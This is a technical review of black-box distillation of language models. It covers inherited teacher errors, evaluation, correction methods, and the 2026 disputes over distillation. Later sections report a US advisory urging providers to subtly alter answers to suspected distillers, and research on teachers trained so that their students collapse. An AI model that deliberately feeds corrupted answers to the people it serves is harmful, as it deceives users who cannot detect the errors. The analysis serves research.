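| | Same score as teacher | Within 2 points | Average difference | Ranking against human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, original prompt | 25% | 74% | +1.36 | 0.743 |
| Student, with checklist | 50% | 91% | −0.34 | 0.708 |
| Teacher | – | – | – | 0.742 |

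Exact agreement doubled, but the student got no better at telling the two groups apart. The small fall in the last column could easily be chance (the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.102 to +0.033). From the start, the student had ranked applicants as well as the teacher and differed only in giving higher scores. If a teacher scores three applicants 1, 2 and 3 and a student scores them 6, 7 and 8, the two never agree but rank the applicants identically. Matching the teacher's scale is still useful when other software uses cut-offs set for the teacher's scores.

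Measuring agreement between the two models also could not reveal an error in the scoring guide they shared. The guide included an instruction not to penalise certain warning signs, such as bounced payments. Each sign had little predictive value alone, but combinations of them should have counted. The error went unnoticed for months, until Pawelek brought in outside labels. The same could happen in distillation if the builder's instructions to the teacher contain a mistake.

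The human decisions are an imperfect standard. Only 37 of the 140 applications led to a loan, and the rest include applicants who dropped out. The decisions also don't show whether a borrower would have repaid.

### What an independent test needs

The most useful addition is a set of labels that no related model produced, either people's judgments or real outcomes such as repayment. A few hundred labels can be enough. In the example at the start of this section, the teacher's answers inflated the student's score by 7 points. If people check 400 of the student's answers, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so an inflation of that size would be clear.

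Where labels are too expensive, a model from another family is a better judge than the teacher. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a very small Qwen model to summarise news, using text from open teachers. Three judges from other model families checked each summary against the full article rather than against the teacher's summary. On 22 short articles, 55% of the summaries were faithful when the student's teacher was a reasoning model, and 74% when it was an ordinary model of the same size. The sample is too small to settle which teacher is better, but the method can detect invented details even if the teacher invented them too.

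A different company's name on the judge doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

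It is therefore better to choose a judge by the mistakes it makes than by who built it. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, found that a judge's approval tended to be less reliable when the model it was judging made similar mistakes. A builder can use the labelled set to see which candidate judge shares the fewest mistakes with the student and its teacher.

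The test questions should also be newer than the training data of both the teacher and the student's starting model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) say in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test private is not enough. For example, a private genetics test based on published case reports may include cases from the teacher's training data. Questions about later events avoid this, but they may still follow a familiar pattern. To check, the builder can change names and numbers that don't affect the difficulty and see whether the score falls.

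Once a builder sends new test questions to a closed service, they can no longer assume that later models haven't seen them. *Data Laundering* cites a review in which about 42% of the papers had exposed benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A builder who wants to test the teacher for shared mistakes should collect all the training text before sending it the questions, and write new questions before using a later version of that teacher.

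## Ways to correct teacher errors without opening the teacher

Majority voting needs only extra queries, but it doesn't remove a teacher's systematic errors. A builder needs outside information to remove those. This section starts with methods that need only stored teacher text and ends with two that need trusted answers and access to the teacher's workings. Those two have strong mathematical guarantees, but a builder can't use them as published with a teacher that returns only text.

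### Feedback on the student's own answers

Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) is the discriminator method that Ye and colleagues tested with the closed GPT-5-Chat. It needs one stored teacher answer per prompt. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score, D. Its training lowers this loss:

discriminator loss = average of −log σ[D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)]

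Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a probability. The student writes several answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When the team stopped updating the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores by writing very long answers (up to 1,300 tokens).

GAD's loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. If the teacher always gives Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, the discriminator can learn to score that wrong answer highly, and the student then gets a higher reward for repeating it. GAD can still reduce errors that the student adds itself. In a toy test with ten possible outputs, a student too simple to match its teacher spread its probability over all ten after fine-tuning, but after GAD it concentrated on outputs it could match. This might also make rare teacher mistakes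 rarer in the student, but it is less likely to reduce systematic mistakes, because these are often the teacher's most common answers.

SODA, the faster method from Chen and colleagues, has no discriminator. It fine-tunes the student briefly on the teacher's text and then lowers:

loss = average of −log σ{β log[p_S(teacher's answer) / p_0(teacher's answer)] − β log[p_S(old answer) / p_0(old answer)]}

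Here the old answer is the one the student gave before any training, p_0 is the student after the brief fine-tuning, and β controls how far the student may drift from p_0. If the student was right and the teacher wrong, both parts of the loss push the student towards the teacher's mistake.

Chen and colleagues assume that the teacher's answer is almost always better than the student's, which they expect to hold for students of 3 to 8 billion weights but less so at around 72 billion. The assumption may have weakened in one of their own tests. When they replaced the student's old answers with fresh ones during training, a 3-billion-weight Qwen student scored 48.5 or 47.8, depending on the timing, instead of 49.2. They attribute the drop to the fresh answers no longer being clearly worse than the teacher's.

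SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Scores fell by about 1 to 2 points when the rejected answers came from another model instead of the student, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from correcting the student's own habits.

In September 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues pointed out a flaw in how GAD builds its reward (*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*). The student learns from differences in score among its own answers to a prompt, but the discriminator is trained only to rank the teacher's answer above them. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0. The discriminator's loss is 0.13. If it scored the better student answer 1 and the worse one −1, its loss would rise to 0.18. For a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same, but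 then the student can't learn from the scores which answer is better.

In a full GAD run, all eight student answers got nearly the same score on about 8.5% of prompts, with a spread under 15% of the overall spread. The proposed fix penalises the discriminator unless the sorted scores are spaced roughly like draws from a bell curve, then stretches the differences before updating the student. This cut the share of nearly flat groups to under 2%. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a Qwen student with 3 billion weights scored 50.2 with the fix and 48.4 with GAD, while the teacher scored 51.2. A Llama student with 1 billion weights scored 44.7 with the fix and 42.6 with GAD, which was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning (43.0).

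The fix helps the student learn from the discriminator, which still rewards answers that resemble the teacher's. The penalty also targets the same spread of scores on every prompt, so it pushes scores apart even when all eight answers make the same mistake.

The evidence therefore mainly shows that these methods improve imitation. The main results are scores from judging models, and GPT-4o, the judge for GAD and SODA, is related to the teacher. A better test of inherited error would compare each student with one fine-tuned on the same teacher text and count how often each gives the teacher's exact wrong answers.

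### Several teachers

A builder can also buy answers from several providers and keep only those the teachers agree on. This removes mistakes that only one teacher makes, but not mistakes the teachers share.

Keeping only the answers on which two teachers agree removes more errors when the teachers make different mistakes. If each teacher is wrong on 20% of four-option questions, their errors are independent, and they pick among the three wrong options at random, they agree on 65% of the questions, and only 2% of the shared answers are wrong. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5 and they pick the same wrong option in 87% of their shared misses, they agree on 82% of the questions, and about 13% of the shared answers are wrong. In this second case, the filter cuts the error rate by less than half.

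*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Adding weaker teachers to a vote can therefore make the training data worse.

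Numerical predictions have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula used earlier for judges, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Combining the strongest teachers may also help least, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of their errors.

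An alternative to voting is to use each teacher for what it does best. In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a student on three open specialists in mathematics, coding and following instructions, derived from the same 3-billion-weight model. Weighting the teachers equally raised the student's average score from 24.9 to 28.0. Choosing one teacher per prompt by its subject raised it to 30.2, close to the score from using the right specialist directly (30.5).

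The team's own method reweighted the teachers at every token, without subject labels, and reached 30.0. It gives more weight to a teacher whose next-token probabilities have moved further than usual from those of the shared starting model. Such a shift suggests specialisation but doesn't guarantee a right answer, and closed services don't supply the probabilities the method needs. Choosing a teacher by subject needs only a label for each prompt, so a builder can do it with closed teachers too. The gain may be smaller when training on text alone, because these experiments trained on token probabilities.

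### Checking the answers

If a program can check answers, a builder can remove the wrong ones, even those the teacher gives consistently. The program may compare a number with an answer key, run code against tests or check a formal proof. On the earlier type S questions, where only 10% of the teacher's samples are right, ten attempts include at least one right answer 65% of the time, and a checker can find it. If every attempt fails, the student gets no example for that question and may keep any misconception it had.

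A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step, so an invalid argument fails even if its conclusion is true. The formal statement may still not match the original question. An answer key verifies only the final answer. A teacher that guesses at random on a four-option question will pick the right option at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time, and a filter based on the answer key will keep whatever reasoning came with it. *PRIME* (2026), a collection of mathematics and engineering solutions for testing checkers, includes a flawed derivation that a checker accepts if it looks only at the result, because the derivation ends in the correct value, 4π.

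Many errors in solutions with right answers don't affect the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a right answer and an error in the reasoning. In eight, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation errors that didn't change the requested conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. But fine-tuning trains the student on every token, including those in side remarks.

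Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, measured what this kind of filter misses in medicine. Their teacher was the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, used only through its online service, and their student was Qwen3-8B. They kept the teacher's solutions to medical exam questions when the final answer was correct. After training, the student's accuracy with a vote of 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.096 to 0.034. But another model, which checked each reasoning step for factual errors, flagged 30.6% of the student's steps before training and 50.3% after.

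Two clinicians labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and they also found more errors after distillation, with increases of about 13 percentage points. In one example, the student chose the right option but confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. The share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training.

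Most of these errors were probably the student's own, since the automatic checker flagged only 17.3% of the teacher's steps. The student seems to have learned to write like a medical expert without learning everything an expert knows. A stricter filter on the teacher's text would fix only some of these errors.

Some of the damage came from how the team collected the training data. When the teacher couldn't produce enough right answers, the team showed it the correct option and asked for reasoning that led to that option. These solutions were only 4.3% of the training data, but training a student without them made the increase in flagged steps about a quarter smaller.

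*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in mathematics. Showing the answer to the model that wrote the solutions lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 16.2 points, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Most of the harm came from solutions that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the model to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss. Repeatedly sampling solutions without showing the answer, and leaving out questions the teacher can't solve, is better. Even then, the student scored 95.1%, against 95.2% before training, so the cleaner data avoided the harm but didn't improve the student.

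### Correcting the student's confidence

A builder can often correct a student's confidence without correcting its answers. The student is open, so its token probabilities are available even if the teacher's are not. Temperature scaling fits one number, τ, to a small set of questions with trusted answers. It then adjusts the student's probability for each option, p_i, by the same rule as in sampling:

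corrected p_i = p_i^(1/τ) / sum over all options j of p_j^(1/τ)

The builder chooses the τ that gives the trusted answers the highest probability, measured by the average of −log p.

Suppose people label 200 two-option questions. The student has 95% confidence on 100 of them and gets 80 right, and has 70% confidence on the other 100 and gets 60 right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.125. The best temperature τ is about 2.1, which lowers the 95% confidence to 80% and the 70% confidence to 60%, so the ECE falls almost to zero. With only 100 questions in each group, the measured accuracies have standard errors of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the calibration would be less exact on new questions.

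The labels used to scale the student's confidence should not come from the teacher. In the earlier example, a student was right on 70% of questions but matched the teacher's answers on 77%. Scaling its confidence to the teacher's answers would leave it about 7 points overconfident.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which option the student prefers. It also can't distinguish a correct answer from an inherited mistake if both have 95% confidence. The fitted τ may not suit other kinds of question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that includes an added constant, applying it to the stated confidence of the open model Qwen3-14B. It worked well on the trivia questions used to fit it but much less well on three other sets of factual questions.

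They propose replacing the stated number with one based on the model's hidden states. The steps are:

1. The model answers 10,000 trivia questions, and another model marks the answers against a key. The team trains a linear probe to predict from the hidden state just before the answer whether the answer will be right.
2. The model writes 20 new solutions to each training question, with a stated confidence in each, and the probe scores them.
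3. The team overwrites the stated confidence with the probe's score. In one example, a wrong answer went from 85 to 66.
4. Another model selects solutions whose wording fits the new number.
5. The team fine-tunes the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these texts. The new model states the corrected confidence by itself, without the probe.

The table gives the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. The last column averages the three sets of questions that the team did not use for fitting or training:

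| Source of the confidence | Trivia questions | Other factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Temperature scaling with an added constant | 0.047 | 0.294 |
| Training on the share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Training on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Training on probe scores averaged over each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

When the team ran the same fine-tuning with the original numbers, the ECE on the other questions stayed at 0.522, so the new numbers produced the improvement. Numbers from the probe worked better than the share of right samples, even though that share measures the model's performance on a question more accurately. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can more easily learn a score based on what its hidden states already contain. The Salesforce experiment on chemistry questions, which used the student's own success rate,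 might therefore do better with a probe.

A builder could apply this method to an open student after black-box distillation, though the paper didn't test that. The method would leave many inherited systematic errors undetected. In a multiple-choice test, the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. The probe still gave these answers an average score of 0.67, and the retrained models also stayed confident in them.

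### Residual-as-Teacher

To correct systematic errors themselves, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, change what the teacher learns to predict. Their method starts with labelled cases and a separate set of unlabelled cases on which the student should do well. In ordinary distillation, the teacher learns from the labelled cases and predicts answers for the unlabelled ones, and the student copies those predictions. The new method never estimates the teacher's error directly. It measures the student's error on the labelled cases and uses the teacher to predict that error elsewhere:

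1. The student predicts the labelled cases. Subtracting the true answers gives its errors, or residuals.
2. The builder retrains the teacher to predict these residuals from the inputs.
3. The teacher predicts the student's residuals on the unlabelled cases.
4. The builder subtracts a multiple η of these predicted residuals from the student's predictions and retrains the student on the results. The four steps repeat until the student stops changing.

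Suppose a teacher always predicts 80% of the true value, whatever it has to learn. If the right answer is 100, an ordinary student learns 80 and stays there. With the new method and η = 1, a student that starts at zero has a residual of −100. The teacher predicts −80, so the student moves to 80. The next residual is −20, the teacher predicts −16, and the student moves to 96. After another round it reaches 99.2. The teacher is still as biased, but its bias now affects only the remaining error. If the teacher predicted zero for some pattern, the student would get no correction for it, so the method can't fix errors on patterns the teacher misses completely.

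Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the student's distance from the best student of its type depends on how well the teacher predicts the final student's residuals. They also construct a class of regression problems in which an ordinary student keeps a fixed error however much labelled data the teacher has, while the new method's error shrinks towards zero at the fastest rate possible with that data. For one moderately smooth pattern, 1,000 times as many labelled cases would cut the squared error to about a hundredth of its original size. A third theorem gives conditions under which the repeated steps converge. These results show that the teacher's bias need not cause lasting error in the student, but they do not show that using the teacher works better than training the student directly on the labelled cases.

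The team trained small open networks on clear photographs from ten classes, then tested them on damaged ones. The new method did better than ordinary distillation on heavily damaged images, especially with a strongly biased teacher, but slightly worse on lightly damaged ones.

The method needs trusted labels and a teacher that the builder can retrain in every round. A text-only service doesn't allow that retraining. Text is also harder to correct than a number, because subtracting one written answer from another has no obvious meaning.

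### Iterative Calibration and Learning

Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, developed a related method for text. It assumes that a builder has a reliable checker for one set of prompts, called the source prompts, but needs a student for other prompts that have no checker. For example, the checker might cover mathematics in English, while the student has to work in another language. The method adjusts a copy of the teacher on the source prompts, and the student learns from that copy. The paper calls this adjustment calibration, but it changes which answers the copy tends to give and is not directly about stated confidence.

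Each round has these steps:

1. The teacher answers a source prompt. The method picks a random position in the answer and compares the teacher's token there with one that the student proposes.
2. It picks one of the two tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities under a reference model, which is a fixed pretrained model. The reference model finishes the answer, and the checker gives it a reward R from 0 to 1.
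3. The method keeps the comparison with probability e^((R − 1)/λ), where λ controls how closely the final student should stay to the reference model. It uses the comparisons it keeps to adjust the copy of the teacher.
4. The student answers prompts that have no checker, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the adjusted copy.

Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B equal probability. Suppose also that answers are always right if they continue from A and always wrong if they continue from B. With λ = 1, the method keeps every comparison where A was picked and 37% of those where B was picked. A is then the pick in 73% of the comparisons kept, so the copy learns to prefer A even if the original teacher preferred B.

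Hu and colleagues prove that the student approaches the best student of its type, without any checked answers to the prompts it will face. The gap between them shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of rounds. This bound falls slowly, reaching a tenth of its starting value after 10,000 rounds. By then the student has written about 150 million answers, and the checker has been used only 10,000 times.

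They also construct an example with eight prompts in which the teacher is better than every possible student. The teacher weakly favours the same verdict on two prompts whose correct answers are opposite. A student trained by direct imitation never matches the best possible student, but one trained with the new method does.

The proof assumes that one set of adjustments describes the best answers to both kinds of prompt. If this is only approximately true, the guarantee gets worse by up to 2λHδ, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and δ is the largest error in a token's log probability. With λ = 0.1, 500 tokens and δ = 0.01, this term equals 1, the full range of the reward, so even a small mismatch could make the guarantee useless for long answers. A teacher error that appears only on the unchecked prompts can also remain.

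The method can't be used with a closed teacher, because it has to adjust a copy of the teacher and compute token probabilities from that copy. Hu and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work, so the method's practical value is unknown even with an open teacher.

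## What providers withhold, forbid and alter

The two methods with the strongest guarantees against a teacher's systematic errors need a teacher that the builder can retrain or copy. But during 2026 the main closed providers restricted access to their models' reasoning, and US security agencies advised them to alter some answers on purpose.

### What a customer receives

The leading American providers don't return all of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude's reasoning arrives in encrypted blocks, which a customer's program cannot read but sends back with the next message. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) says that Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, to make collected transcripts less useful for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the reasoning that OpenAI withholds "protected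 reasoning". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning to users and then hid it, probably for fear of distillation.

Providers also withhold a closed teacher's full token probabilities. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, July 2026) reported no evidence that distillers were getting them. A researcher therefore has to estimate the teacher's error rate on a question by sampling answers and counting the mistakes. If the teacher gets a question wrong in 20% of its samples, measuring that rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 400 samples, so 1,000 such questions take 400,000 requests.

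Providers also limit what customers can change in a conversation. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's service returns an error if a customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block of reasoning. The same rule covers four other recent Claude models for accounts created since 31 August 2026. Customers can instead choose to drop the affected reasoning, so that the model answers without it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's service drops the reasoning automatically.

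This makes it harder to test whether one misleading sentence early in a conversation caused a teacher's mistake. The obvious test is to change only that sentence, but the teacher then loses its earlier reasoning as well, so two things change at once. On four of its models, Anthropic also accepts reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked one, so another research group can't continue a shared conversation with the reasoning intact.

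### Training without the full reasoning

OpenAI tested how much the missing reasoning matters by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. According to O'Shei, after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on high-level summaries.

A summary can also change what the student learns about confidence. For example, a teacher's full reasoning might compare Dodoma and Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, check facts about each, and choose Dodoma while expressing some doubt. If the summary says only that the capital is Dodoma, it leaves out both the check and the doubt, so the student can't learn from them. This could weaken the improvement in stated confidence that Yoon and colleagues found in a student of the open DeepSeek-R1. Nobody seems to have compared the calibration of students trained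 on full and summarised reasoning.

Hidden reasoning also makes a teacher's mistakes harder to explain. When a closed teacher gives a wrong total, an outsider can't tell whether it started from a false fact or slipped in the arithmetic. Correcting a false fact takes outside information, while an arithmetic slip may disappear in a majority vote over several answers. The provider's summary of the reasoning may also contain a mistake that the full reasoning did not.

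It is less certain how much protection the provider gains. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student is trained further. A builder should also test again for inherited mistakes after any reinforcement learning, because the student may have changed a good deal since it copied the teacher.

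### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's help page describes industrial-scale illicit distillation as "prohibited by our Usage Policy and Terms of Service". Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged recent campaigns by Chinese companies to be breaches of contract, because the aim was to train competing models. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation more broadly, as the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to improve any other model.

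The providers don't object to distillation itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it widely used and legitimate, and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. OpenAI has also sold a service for fine-tuning its closed models, which Cloud and colleagues used in their owl experiment. A student model trained through that service is also closed. Its builder can ask it questions, but can't fit a probe to its hidden states or use Talaei and colleagues' method for exposing hidden preferences.

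Breaking these terms is not necessarily theft. Sokhansanj, writing about American law, argues that copyright doesn't protect a model's outputs because an AI system can't be an author, and that distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaching terms alone has generally not violated the main US computer-crime law, though using false identities to get back in after a ban might.

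Sokhansanj accepts that hidden reasoning would make a stronger trade secret case, but saw no evidence in July that distillers were obtaining it. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that distillers were obtaining it, so this part of the argument now looks weaker.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI also made complaints that month. The Decoder describes one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and a memo to Congress in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek.

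Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers. The last column divides each total by the length of the period:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
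| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

These counts come from Anthropic, which matched accounts to companies using network addresses, request data and some corroboration from other firms. Outsiders can't check these matches. The counts also cover exchanges, which aren't the same as training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected.

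DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and Zhipu and Xiaomi used it to judge answers. A student model can pick up a closed model's preferences this way without training on any of its text. DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. If so, the resulting bias came from DeepSeek's instructions, and asking Claude ordinary political questions would not reveal it.

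Anthropic also reports that Moonshot secretly answered some customers with Claude instead of its own Kimi model, relaying almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. Anyone who collected training text from these services at the time may have named the wrong teacher. A control student trained on "Kimi" text could then share Claude's mistakes, which would hide inheritance from Claude. Running an open-weight teacher on one's own machines avoids this problem.

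In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90–99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic's estimates presumably leave out any collection it can't detect. According to O'Shei, OpenAI reported that its own test attacks on protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

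### The agencies' list of teachers

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It calls distillation the core of AI development at six companies, and for several companies it names the closed models each one used.

The list for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The advisory names 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. But eight of the 12 models came out later:

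| Model on the list | Released |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough. The remaining two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI release. DeepSeek published updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, so some of the later models could have supplied data for those updates. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the advisory covers. The list for Moonshot has a different problem, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

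These errors don't rule out distillation by DeepSeek, but they make the list unreliable for tracing where R1's mistakes came from. Their origin matters because R1 was the open teacher in many of the experiments on reasoning students. If R1 learned from GPT-4o's text, some of the faults it passed on may have started in a closed model.

### How much distillation explains

Sokhansanj doubts that distillation explains as much of the Chinese companies' progress as the accusations suggest, and notes that DeepSeek is among China's strongest developers even though the February count attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. But 150,000 exchanges is not a small dataset. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples, and DeepSeek trained its own distilled students on 800,000. Anthropic has since reported far more traffic from DeepSeek, although the July 2026 exchanges came too late to explain the models that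 made DeepSeek well known.

None of these counts measures what distillation contributed. Measuring it would require something like a control student trained without the American text. Sokhansanj proposes that a US government centre study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open models would provide the same help.

Anthropic says it has done some research of this kind and found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber misuse even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It also found that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student. This fits the behavior of DeepSeek-R1's students, which rarely evaded political questions that R1 refused to answer. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, calls unchecked distillation a strategic vulnerability and notes that China's security services have adopted models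 from DeepSeek and other developers.

The case for allowing distillation is mainly about competition. Sokhansanj argues that leading companies trained their own models on other people's work, and that letting them stop others from learning from those models would concentrate power further. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's accusations that the company had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. The White House's science adviser has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, and Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Another reason to allow distillation, at least for research, is that experimenters have to train student models on a closed teacher's text to find out which faults it passes on.

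### Answers altered on purpose

The September advisory also recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", so that distillers gain less. Anthropic had said in February it was developing ways to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. The defences it described in September include blocking requests, summarising and encrypting reasoning, and checking identities, but they do not include deliberately giving wrong answers.

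If a provider follows the advice, a student's training data may contain deliberate errors that the builder can't tell from ordinary ones. Suppose a teacher normally gets 5% of the builder's questions wrong, and the provider, suspecting distillation, makes another 5% of the answers wrong. Out of 10,000 stored answers, about 1,000 are wrong, and fine-tuning teaches the student all of them in the same way. A good answer key would catch both kinds of error, but it wouldn't show which 500 were deliberate. For open-ended text without a key, the builder may never notice either kind.

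Voting across several samples will often correct a provider's changes if the provider alters each reply independently, because the unaltered replies can outvote the altered ones. If the provider gives the same false answer every time, the alteration behaves like a systematic error, and voting won't remove it.

Altered answers also undermine the usual test of whether a student model inherited a mistake, which is to ask the teacher the same question. If the provider has since cleared the account of suspicion, the teacher will now answer correctly, and the builder may conclude that the student lacked the capacity to learn the right answer. Builders should therefore keep every reply exactly as they received it and search those replies for the mistake before attributing it to the student. Finding it there would show that the mistake was in the training data, but not whether the provider planted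 it, since the teacher might have made it by chance or the provider might have changed the model.

According to the advisory, the accused companies run elaborate quality checks to detect countermeasures. A university group or small firm that a provider wrongly suspects is much less likely to have such checks, and may release its student model without knowing it is flawed.

### Teachers that ruin their students

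A provider could instead change the teacher itself, so that its answers stay good but its students fail. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, built teachers of this kind from the open Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each teacher by reinforcement learning to increase:

average of [task reward − β × drift from the original teacher + η × distance from a small model]

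The task reward keeps the answers good, and the second term keeps the teacher close to its original behaviour. The small model, which stands in for a future student, is Gemma-3-1B for the first teacher and Qwen3-0.6B for the second. Its distance from the teacher is log [p(answer) under the teacher / p(answer) under the small model], averaged over the teacher's answers. With η = 1, the teacher gets more reward for right answers to which the small model assigns low probability. With η = −1, it learns to write more like the small model. The paper calls this calibration, but it does not involve matching confidence to accuracy.

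The team then trained students somewhat larger than the stand-ins. The table gives accuracy on fairly hard mathematics problems (level 4 of the Big-Math collection), five-option commonsense questions and a broad knowledge test:

| Model | Mathematics | Commonsense | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma teacher, original | 63.9% | 78.6% | 52.8% |
| Gemma teacher, η = 1 | 64.9% | 79.1% | 60.8% |
| Gemma student before distillation | 41.3% | 68.9% | 34.4% |
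| Student of original teacher | 49.5% | 70.5% | 39.2% |
| Student of η = 1 teacher | 16.5% | 27.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen teacher, original | 62.5% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Qwen teacher, η = 1 | 65.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen student before distillation | 52.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% |
| Student of original teacher | 50.2% | 74.0% | 45.7% |
| Student of η = 1 teacher | 21.5% | 26.3% | 12.3% |

Both altered teachers scored at least as well as before on these tests, but their students did far worse than they had without distillation. On the commonsense questions, the students did little better than guessing, which would score 20%. With η = −1, the same method helped, and the Qwen student scored 61.5% in mathematics instead of 50.2%.

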